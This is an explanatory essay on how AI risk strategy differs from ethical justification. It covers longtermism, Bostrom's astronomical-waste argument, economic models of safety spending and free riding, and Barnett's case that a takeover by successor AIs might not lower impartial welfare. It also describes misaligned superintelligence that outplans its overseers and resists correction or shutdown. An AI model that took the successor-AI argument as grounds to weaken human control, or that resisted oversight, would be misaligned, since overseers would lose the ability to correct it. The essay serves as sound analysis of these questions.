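# Strategy and Ethical Justification in AI Risk Work: Acting on One's Own Preferences or for the Common Good

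## What is the difference between justifying an AI strategy and choosing one?

AI risk work is research, policy and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI from killing humanity or permanently taking control of its future. Much of the worry is that an AI system may pursue goals its developers never intended, because they train it instead of writing out its goals line by line. Researchers call this failure misalignment. It is a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because such a system could out-plan its overseers and stop them from correcting it or switching it off. Humanity might then die out, or live on with no say in its future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been.

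People in the field disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard doom as almost certain and want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Others think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would warrant an indefinite moratorium. Bostrom himself stresses what a successful launch could bring, including cures for disease and ageing.

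People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what their plans should be based on. Suppose two researchers both want to delay advanced AI by ten years. One wants her children to grow old and thinks a delay improves their chances. The other thinks a delay would be best for all beings who will ever live, and that everyone therefore ought to support it. The first researcher has a strategy, because she picks actions by how well they lead to a future she already prefers. The second offers an ethical justification, which is a reason meant to apply to everyone, whatever they want. Both could be wrong about whether a delay helps, but the second could also be wrong about morality.

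### Advice and obligation

"If you do not want everyone to die, do not do this" is strategic advice. Suppose an engineer says it to a company that is about to launch a system with untested safeguards. She makes the factual claim that the launch would probably kill everyone, and relies on the listener's wish to avoid that. She does not claim that everyone's death would be wrong. A listener who hoped for human extinction could accept her factual claim and launch the system sooner. Her argument would apply to that listener only if she added the premise that killing everyone is wrong whatever anyone wants.

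Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) named the two forms. A categorical imperative applies to people simply because they have rational wills, while a hypothetical imperative applies only if they have willed a particular end. Willing an end means committing to it, which is more than wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example "if you want pastrami, try the corner deli", which is not a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, because it isn't irrational to have a desire and not act on it. So the engineer's warning is only advice to someone who would prefer that humanity survive. It is a hypothetical imperative for someone who has made survival an aim, because it would be irrational to keep that aim while refusing the steps it requires.

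Scholars dispute what such an imperative demands. On the standard reading, it requires everyone either to take the means or to give up the end. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, argues that Kant thought it bound only people who have the end. The practical result is similar, since a person without the end doesn't have to take the means on either reading.

Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so the engineer loses few listeners by leaving morality out. But the advice is still conditional on wanting this. Kant thought that people's own happiness was the only non-moral end they have by natural necessity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats even the wish to stay alive as an end a person might not have had. Some writers on AI prefer the conditional form because they are moral anti-realists, who hold that no moral truths exist independently of what anyone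 values. Others use it to reach readers whose ethics differ from their own.

The engineer's wish that not everyone should die gives little guidance for choosing a strategy. A future in which one person in a hundred survives would satisfy it, and so would a thousand-year delay during which everyone now alive dies of old age. Anyone deciding how much risk to run, or how long to wait, has to be more specific about whose fate matters.

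### Five standpoints

A standpoint fixes whose interests or preferences a strategy counts. Five of them cover most of the debate.

| Standpoint | Who counts | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| The strategist | The person making the choice | Everyone else, except where the strategist happens to care about them |
| The strategist's community | Family and friends, a movement, a nation | Outsiders, now and later |
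| People now alive | About eight billion people | People not yet born; animals |
| Humanity with its descendants | Everyone now alive and all later generations | Animals; AI systems that are not humanity's descendants |
| All sentient beings | Every being that can fare well or badly, at any time, including animals and any AI systems with feelings | No being that has a welfare |

Strategy and ethics can each take a narrow or a wide standpoint. A person who simply cares about every sentient being may plan accordingly, without supposing that anyone else must do the same, and so have a strategy from the widest standpoint. Conversely, "every parent ought to put their own children first" is a full ethical claim, addressed to everyone, under which each parent should act from a narrow standpoint.

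Philosophers use the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" to describe what differs in the second case. An agent-neutral reason makes no essential reference to the person who has it, so it is a reason for anyone able to act on it. An agent-relative reason does refer to that person, so it may not be a reason for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of phoning a friend. If the reason to call her is that it would make someone happy, the reason is neutral, and calling a stranger who would be equally cheered would do as well. If it matters that she is the caller's own friend, the reason is relative. Utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total welfare, is based on neutral reasons. Ethical egoism, the theory that each person should promote their own welfare, is based on relative ones, even though egoists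 address it to everyone.

### Whose interests count, and with what weight

Much confusion in arguments about AI strategy arises because people use the word "impartial" to answer both whose interests count (scope) and whether a given benefit matters equally whoever receives it (weight). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists these separately among the claims of classic utilitarianism. "Universal Consequentialism" counts the consequences for all people or all sentient beings, not only for the agent, the agent's society or people now alive. "Equal Consideration" gives similar benefits the same importance, rather than giving extra weight to the worst off. Most pairs of claims on the list are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject another.

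Changing how much people count and changing who is counted are different, but they can lead to the same choice. Suppose a government can pay for one of two health programmes. The first would give ten extra years of life to each of a million citizens, and the second would give fifteen extra years to each of a million foreigners. If everyone counts equally, the totals are 10 million and 15 million years, so the government chooses the programme for foreigners. If each citizen's year counts double, the totals become 20 million and 15 million, so it chooses the programme for citizens, although the calculation still includes all two million people. If the government instead leaves foreigners out and counts all citizens equally, the totals are 10 million and zero, and it again chooses the programme for citizens.

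Impartiality is always toward some group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, in which a person is impartial in some respect toward a group if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members gain or lose by them. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among the job candidates, and impartial among her five children in the care she gives them, while caring for her own children far more than for anyone else's.

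Under this definition, a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone now alive, counting a year of life in Lagos the same as a year in London, is impartial among the living but partial to them over everyone who might come later. Critics in the AI debate who call her calculation "selfish" or "biased" therefore need to say which group they have in mind. In what follows, "impartial welfare" means welfare summed over all beings who can have it, with no extra weight for anyone's own group, species or time. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called this outlook the point of view "of the Universe". In debates about AI, "the common good" usually refers to some sum of this kind.

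Partial preferences, which give extra weight to particular people or groups, need not be selfish. Lange (2022) takes the ordinary case to be a person who feels she owes more to her children, spouse and friends than to strangers, and who grieves when they fare badly. A father who would die for his daughter is strongly partial but not selfish. Loyalty to a community or a country is also partial, and many people regard it as a virtue. Some moral philosophers defend partiality on impartial grounds. Brad Hooker, for example, holds that rules chosen from an impartial standpoint would leave people considerable room to favour those close to them. A strategist who puts her own country first may therefore have an ethical justification available, though she may decline to look for one.

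### The size of the future

Standpoints differ most in how they weigh the future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in decisions now. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) considers consequences thousands or even millions of years away. Recorded history goes back 5,000 years. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) points out that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of that paper, separates two versions of strong longtermism, one about the value of present actions and one about what people should do. Someone could accept that the far future holds most of the value at stake and still deny that anyone has a duty to put it first.

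On a person-affecting view, by contrast, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which in this debate means people who already exist. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no additional loss, because nobody exists to suffer it.

Two decades before his working paper on timing, Bostrom brought these views together in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which shaped much later thinking about existential risk. The article begins by estimating how many people the reachable universe could support. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each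 life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom puts this at about 10²⁹ a second; an exact division gives roughly a third of that, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also calculates the loss assuming 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. It is still over 10¹³ potential lives a second.

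In Bostrom's argument, settling space one second sooner would create more lives than almost any charity could hope to save. He still concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because an existential catastrophe would rule out settlement entirely. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people alive today could plausibly speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades, so the delays they could cause would lose very little of the time available.

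Bostrom does not print the calculation behind that figure, but a simple model reproduces it. Let *p* be the chance that civilisation survives to settle the stars, *T* the number of years for which it could use them, and *D* the delay. If value accrues at a steady rate, the expected total is proportional to *p*(*T* − *D*). A delay that raises *p* by 0.01 breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*) = *pT*, which gives *D* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

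When *T* is one billion years, the break-even delay is 10 million years if *p* is 0.99 and nearly 20 million if *p* is 0.5. The model also implies that a ten-year delay would break even if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

The figure of 10³⁸ lives cancels out of this calculation because population size multiplies both sides. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends only on how long the future could last. The vast numbers matter when comparing existential risk reduction with causes such as poverty or disease.

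Bostrom's result assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He says that the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of future goods, but the discount rate would have to be very low. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, the same model cuts the break-even delay from 10 million years to between one and two years. The model also leaves out other dangers during the wait. If the annual chance of some unrelated existential catastrophe were one in a thousand, about ten years of delay would cancel the whole percentage point of risk reduction. A planner who counts impartial welfare therefore has reason to keep a delay short if the years before launch are dangerous.

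Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" in 2003 for the value lost by delaying expansion into space, the smaller of the two losses in his argument. According to the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry, writers who use the phrase in arguments for longtermism now usually mean the value lost if that expansion fails or is flawed.

Bostrom was also explicit that his conclusion depends on the ethical view one starts from. In the article's last section, he asks what follows for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. He first defines that view to include people who will come to exist, but notes that this adds almost nobody in practice. Any act with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. The view therefore mainly concerns people now alive. If none of them will live long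 enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considers a loss of that size comparable to those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so he regards preventing it as very important but not as overriding everything else.

The assessment changes if some people now alive might survive into that future, for instance through a cure for ageing. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 per cent, and the possible gain to each survivor is so large that even a small chance matters a great deal. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue on similar grounds that person-affecting views may lead to longtermism, since a person who might live for thousands of years has a personal stake in the far future. But existing people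 benefit only if they live until the technology arrives, which gives speed a value it lacks when everyone who might ever live is counted. Where speed and safety conflict, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety. A utilitarian who counts only existing people has to weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, a trade-off Bostrom did not quantify until his 2026 paper.

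## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on the common good?

Arguments for reducing AI risk often start from the size of the future, as Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste does. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that they could start from the danger to people alive today. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had come to describe work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war as longtermist. Alexander replied that these dangers fall mostly within this century. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. If that is right, misaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and people can object to that without having a view about people in the year 30,000.

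The journalist Matthew Yglesias makes the same point in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. Suppose a team handing out bed nets against malaria discovered a new parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The team would have to convince the public that the parasite was real, but it wouldn't have to convert anyone to the moral outlook that had led it to work on malaria. Yglesias concludes that the real dispute about AI is empirical, because anyone who believed that extinction was likely within 20 to 40 years would agree that it mattered, even if they cared only about themselves and their family.

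Alexander was partly giving advice on persuasion, and there is little evidence on that. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind strong longtermism, replied in the comments that audience tests had found similar reactions to messages about longtermism and about existential risk. Another commenter objected that two of the three most successful messages were mainly about risk. The tests did not include a message specifically about AI.

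Alexander's larger claim was that people who plan for the far future and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years would rarely choose differently. He had to invent a case in which they would. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths, so a donor who counts only those people is indifferent. A donor who also counts everyone who could be born later strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that such choices come up in practice.

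Commenters suggested more realistic cases. If only people alive today count, a pandemic that kills 99 per cent of them is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, so a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation is worth little. The same refuge may be worth a great deal to someone who also counts later generations. The argument from personal danger also works only if the danger is large. One commenter pointed out that a longtermist would still rank AI among the most important problems if the risk over the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, but that this is much less clear for someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

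MacAskill worried about what people recruited through fear for their own lives would do later. They might leave the field if AI progress slowed, or want a well-aligned superintelligence sooner once they noticed how much it could do for them. They might also overlook a danger he takes very seriously, that people could keep control of AI and use it to lock in bad values.

These objections mostly concern which risks to tackle and what to do after the immediate danger has passed. They don't undermine Alexander's basic claim for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Economists have tools for working out how much people alive today should then pay for their own safety.

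### What the living would pay

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans cut back their activity so much that the economy lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, treats the comparison as suggestive only, and notes that few people believe 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison has another weakness. People who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk of infection whatever their neighbours did, but staying at home would not protect anyone from a superintelligence.

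American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, a figure they derive largely from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The sum is less strange than it looks because it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. But it is worth paying only if money can remove the risk, and Jones built a model to account for that.

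In the model, one representative person stands for the whole population. She divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*, and at the end of a period of *T* years she faces a single chance δ of extinction. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit she gets from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts that value because it comes later. She should go on spending until another dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it adds to her expected future. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending as follows:

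δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*).

If nobody spends anything, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk. *N* people each spend *x*, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as their combined spending rises.

Jones's baseline assumes that the initial risk, δ₀, is 1 per cent, that spending could remove half of it, and that the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

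A rough version of the calculation shows why the answer is so high. Jones puts the value of the remaining life at about 120 times a year's consumption, after discounting and subtracting the decade that will have passed. Removing half of a 1 per cent risk to it is worth 0.6 of a year's consumption. The spending lasts ten years, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety (0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3). If the product were below 1, the best amount to spend would be zero.

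| Change from Jones's baseline | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent was justified in 65 per cent of runs, but in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. For instance, with an initial risk of 0.1 per cent and everything else at the baseline, the first dollar buys only 30 cents' worth of safety.

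When Jones gave some weight to one future generation the size of the present one, average spending rose to 18.4 per cent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15 per cent. Concern for later people therefore raises spending considerably, but spending is substantial in most runs even without it.

How much the spending would reduce AI risk is the least certain part of the calculation. Nobody has measured this, so Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. His average result of 8.1 per cent depends on that assumption. He also assumes that AI will be developed regardless, so the model cannot settle whether to delay it.

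### What passes an ordinary government test

A more cautious calculation also supports much higher spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to get a 17 per cent chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war will kill at least five billion people in the next hundred years. If the risk is constant over time, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

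Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The package costs about $1,200 per head and gives the average living American a benefit worth nearly $1,600. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

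The weak point is the estimated 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which rests on their judgement that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds resembling ours. Most of the package also goes to pandemics, which get about $300 billion, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. But on the same conservative assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

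Jones's figures are much larger. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, and spending at that rate would use up Shulman and Thornley's AI budget for the decade in about two weeks. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of specific measures that a government could adopt now, whereas Jones assumes that additional money always buys some additional safety. The smaller figure is the safer guide to what a government could usefully spend soon, though it would be too small if researchers found ways to use more.

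Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to base policy on the interests of future generations. A government that did so consistently would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it. The two also think this approach would gain little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of that risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

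Shulman and Thornley see a role for longtermism in paying for refuges, which would save few people now alive but could allow civilisation to recover. They argue that longtermists should try to persuade their fellow citizens to care about such projects, and that governments should then count whatever people are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, this would justify $1.65 billion of annual spending, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

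### Free riding

A self-interested citizen may therefore want her government to spend much more on preventing catastrophe. It does not follow that she should work for this herself, because the burden would fall on her while the extra safety would go to everyone, including people who did nothing. She does best for herself by leaving the work to others and enjoying the result, which economists call free riding. When everyone reasons this way, nobody does the work, and everyone is worse off than if they had shared it.

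The value of reducing AI risk depends on how many people the person acting cares about. If a life is valued at $10 million, an action that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 to someone who cares only about themselves, and about $80 billion to someone who cares equally about all 8 billion people alive.

| Who counts | Number of people | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
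| The person acting | 1 | $10 |
| Her community, each member valued as much as herself | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | $80 billion |

A week of unpaid work would be worth doing for a benefit worth $10,000, but not for one worth $10. The $80 billion is what the action is worth to someone who chooses to value every life at the American figure. Nobody could collect that sum, because most of the world's people are too poor to pay American prices for safety.

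The problem does not appear in Jones's results because his representative person decides for everybody at once. When she spends a dollar, so does everyone else, and the risk responds to the total. If she spent a dollar while 330 million other Americans did not change their spending, her return would fall from three dollars to less than a millionth of a cent. Jones calls the calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations, but it describes a selfish population that acts together. He recognises that individual decisions would not produce this outcome, and asks whether governments should fund safety research by taxing AI chips, which would prevent free riding by making everyone pay.

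Voting falls between wanting a policy and working for it. On the conservative figures above, the package is worth about $350 more to the average living American than it costs her. If her vote had a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether the government adopted it, voting would be worth a few thousandths of a cent to her, too little to justify the walk to the polling station. But if she is going to vote anyway, supporting the policy takes no extra effort, so even that small expected benefit gives her a self-interested reason to vote for it.

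Countries can free ride too. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative assumptions, it would be worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not pay for it alone. But a group of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it paid.

### How much care for others is enough?

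*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) accepts that the danger to any one person probably isn't a selfish reason to work on AI risk, any more than a warming climate is a selfish reason to work on climate change. The personal benefit is small even for someone unusually effective. A model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* implies that one extra career in the field lowers existential risk by 49 in a million. That estimate is generous because it assumes a risk above 20 per cent and a field of only 350 people, and its author calls the model extremely naive. Yet a reduction of that size is worth only $490 to the person who changes career.

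Suppose the change costs her $50,000 a year in lost pay for 30 years, or $1.5 million. If she cares about 1,000 people as much as herself, the career is worth $490,000 to her, about a third of the cost. She would need to care that much about roughly 3,100 people for the sacrifice to make sense. Her family and friends are too few, but a large movement or a small town might be enough.

Weak concern for many people can have the same effect as caring about thousands of people as much as oneself, which hardly anyone does. If she gave each of 330 million Americans one hundred-thousandth of the weight she gives herself, their added safety would be worth about $1.6 million to her. Giving each of the world's 8 billion people a weight of one in 2.5 million would produce about the same value. If her career lowered the risk by only one in a million, she would need to give each American about 1/2,200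 of her own weight, or each person in the world about 1/53,000. Ordinary patriotism or humanitarian feeling could easily be that strong. So the sacrifice can make sense for someone who is very partial to herself and gives no weight to people not yet born.

The calculation also depends on influence. A senior official who could lower the risk by a full percentage point would gain $100,000 worth of safety for herself and $100 million worth for a community of 1,000. Her loyalty to that community could justify giving up a great deal. Few people have that much influence, and Eli Lifland argues in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) that most people who cared only about themselves, their families or a small community would do better to enjoy the time they have.

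Anyone who cares about strangers could also help them in other ways. Lifland compared the cost of saving a life through different causes, counting only people now alive. For AI, he assumed that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, saving eight million lives on average at $375 each. Global health work such as distributing bed nets cost $4,500 a life. AI looks better on those figures, but Lifland considered them so uncertain that he called the causes roughly equal. One commenter thought that further spending on existential risk would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. That would raise the cost of saving a life through AI safety to between $3,750 and $37,500, so bed nets would usually save a life for less. The 10 per cent risk is also Ord's estimate for a whole century, during which most people now alive will die of something else.

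Shulman and Thornley's package does worse by this standard. Lowering the chance of five billion deaths by one in a thousand saves five million people on average, at $80,000 each. The package passes an American cost-benefit test because the government is willing to spend $7 million to save one of its citizens. A donor who values all living people equally, and can save someone from malaria for $4,500, has reason to give to bed nets instead, unless AI safety in particular is much cheaper than the package as a whole. Concern for future people can change her decision. Alexander told Lifland that his own position rested on a sense that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. This modest concern for the future goes beyond the personal danger he began with.

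Yglesias doubts that most people face this choice. He writes five columns a week, and repeating himself about AI in all of them would help nobody. He therefore believes he does almost everything he can about the risk in very little time. He also gives a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health. For people in his position, helping with AI risk takes an occasional column or a vote, so a little concern for others is enough to justify it.

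Self-interest gives people reason to want governments to spend more on AI safety, to vote for candidates who would do it, and to take a safety job that pays as well as the alternatives. It does not support a career of sacrifice, which requires some concern for a large number of other people, though far less than impartial concern for everyone. More government spending also needs advocates who will work for it before most voters are interested. Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to fill that role because they are willing to spend their own time and money on a danger that threatens everyone.

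## Does impartial welfare favour keeping humans in charge?

People who give moral weight to everyone who might ever live have the strongest motive to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk, provided that a catastrophe would destroy most of the future's potential value. Bostrom made that assumption in *Astronomical Waste*. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach that tries to avoid futures with roughly no value, such as human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, thinks an AI takeover may not belong in that category. He argued in April 2024 and again in early 2025 that a takeover could leave behind a civilisation of successor AIs, which would be in charge after humans had died out or lost control.

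His argument has five premises:

1. The usual case for delaying AI starts from Bostrom's claim that avoiding an existential catastrophe matters far more than settling space sooner, and adds that a delay would make an AI catastrophe less likely.
2. Bostrom's claim holds for an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, because nobody would be left to build another civilisation.
3. AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could go on to settle the galaxy themselves.
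4. An impartial utilitarian gives a being's welfare the same weight whatever its species and whatever it is made of.
5. Supporters of delay have offered little evidence that a civilisation run by such AIs would contain less welfare than one run by humans.

Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. He doesn't think extinction would be acceptable, because it would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. He also grants that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that successor AIs would lack consciousness or would have goals that lead to suffering, but he complains that people rarely make that argument in detail.

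The conclusion about people's motives is stronger than the premises allow. Nate Soares, for example, expects a takeover to leave a universe with little or no conscious experience. Someone who shares that expectation can favour delay on purely utilitarian grounds. She still has to defend the expectation, but failing to do so doesn't make her partial to humans. Barnett's evidence about what supporters of delay believe is also informal, since it comes from his conversations, his reading and a Twitter poll.

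### Three moral perspectives

In a 2024 essay, Barnett compares three views of what matters by whether each supports alignment research (work on making AIs share human preferences) and whether each supports delay.

| Perspective | Alignment research | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long term, counted impartially | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
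| The welfare of people now alive, or alive soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk is below about one in three |

Only the wish to preserve the species clearly supports a long delay. Someone who held that view would postpone a cure for ageing by a hundred years, and let billions of people die, to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects the view as speciesist, though whether a preference for humans is arbitrary is a separate dispute. He is drawn to the other two perspectives, so he supports alignment research but not a pause. His one-in-three threshold for people now alive comes from an economic model that is sensitive to how much they would gain from wealth and longer lives.

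### How equal would the two futures have to be?

"Plausibly neutral" is a demanding claim when the stakes are this large. The model used earlier for Bostrom's argument can show how demanding. Here *p* is the chance that humans stay in charge, while *T* is still the number of usable years and *D* the delay. Bostrom's reasoning gives a future without humans no value. Suppose instead that a year of civilisation run by successor AIs is worth *r* times as much as a year run by humans. The expected total is then proportional to

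[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*](*T* − *D*).

If *p* is 0.9, *T* is a billion years, and a delay would raise *p* by 0.01, the longest delay worth accepting is as follows.

| Value of an AI-run future (*r*) | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 (the asteroid case) | 11 million years |
| 0.5 | 5.2 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 1 | None |
| 1.1 | None; keeping humans in charge does harm |

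A ten-year delay would do as much good as harm if successor AIs were expected to do worse than humans by only one part in a million. So Barnett can't conclude that delay is neutral just because we don't know which future is better, unless the two futures have almost exactly the same expected value. If they don't, an impartial utilitarian should care a great deal about who is in charge, though she may not know which side to favour.

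The value of *r* affects practical decisions more when waiting is dangerous. If the annual chance of an unrelated catastrophe is again one in a thousand, the longest delay worth accepting falls from about 11 years in the asteroid case to about one year when *r* is 0.9. Barnett is therefore right that the asteroid comparison can badly overstate the case for waiting, even if successor AIs would do somewhat worse than humans.

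### Would successor AIs have welfare?

Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could copy. Even an AI with strange goals could be conscious. If it wanted only to make paperclips, it might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

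One commenter thought this would not persuade people who see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. These people think joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans happen to steer towards, and a machine could be very good at steering without having any of them. Evolution may have produced consciousness several times in animals because of constraints that engineers don't face.

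The most systematic evidence on whether current AI is conscious comes from the Digital Consciousness Model, a statistical model that researchers at Rethink Priorities built to avoid relying on any one theory of consciousness. They asked experts whether humans, chickens, the best language models of 2024, and ELIZA (a simple chat program from the 1960s) had each of more than 200 properties that might indicate consciousness. They then calculated how strongly the answers supported consciousness according to 13 perspectives. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in the 2024 language models, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for ELIZA.

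How far this should change someone's mind depends on where they started. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* points out that the model's results are very sensitive to the prior, the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is three times as likely if a system is not conscious as if it is. Someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 25 per cent, while someone who started at 90 per cent should move only to 75 per cent. The systems studied are also old chatbots, which may have little in common with AIs capable of running a civilisation.

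Consciousness also differs from welfare. A commenter on *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways* objected that conscious AIs might be unable to feel good or bad, or might feel so little that their welfare was negligible. A utilitarian needs to know the average welfare per AI multiplied by the number of AIs, which the model doesn't estimate. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to matter morally. Utilitarians who equate welfare with satisfied preferences might then have to count AIs that feel nothing.

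However, counting preferences doesn't clearly favour successor AIs. Another commenter argued that AIs who don't yet exist have no preferences, so not creating them doesn't wrong them, whereas most living people strongly want humanity to continue. This argument decides the question only if the alternative to successor AIs is an empty universe. If humans or AIs will fill the future either way, an impartial planner still has to compare how well their lives would go.

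### Would they create as much of it?

A civilisation run by humans would probably use vast numbers of AIs too, so the comparison is not simply between a universe of humans and a universe of AIs. Barnett expects the makers of those AIs to decide whether to make them conscious mainly on cost, and he sees no reason to expect a different outcome under AI rule.

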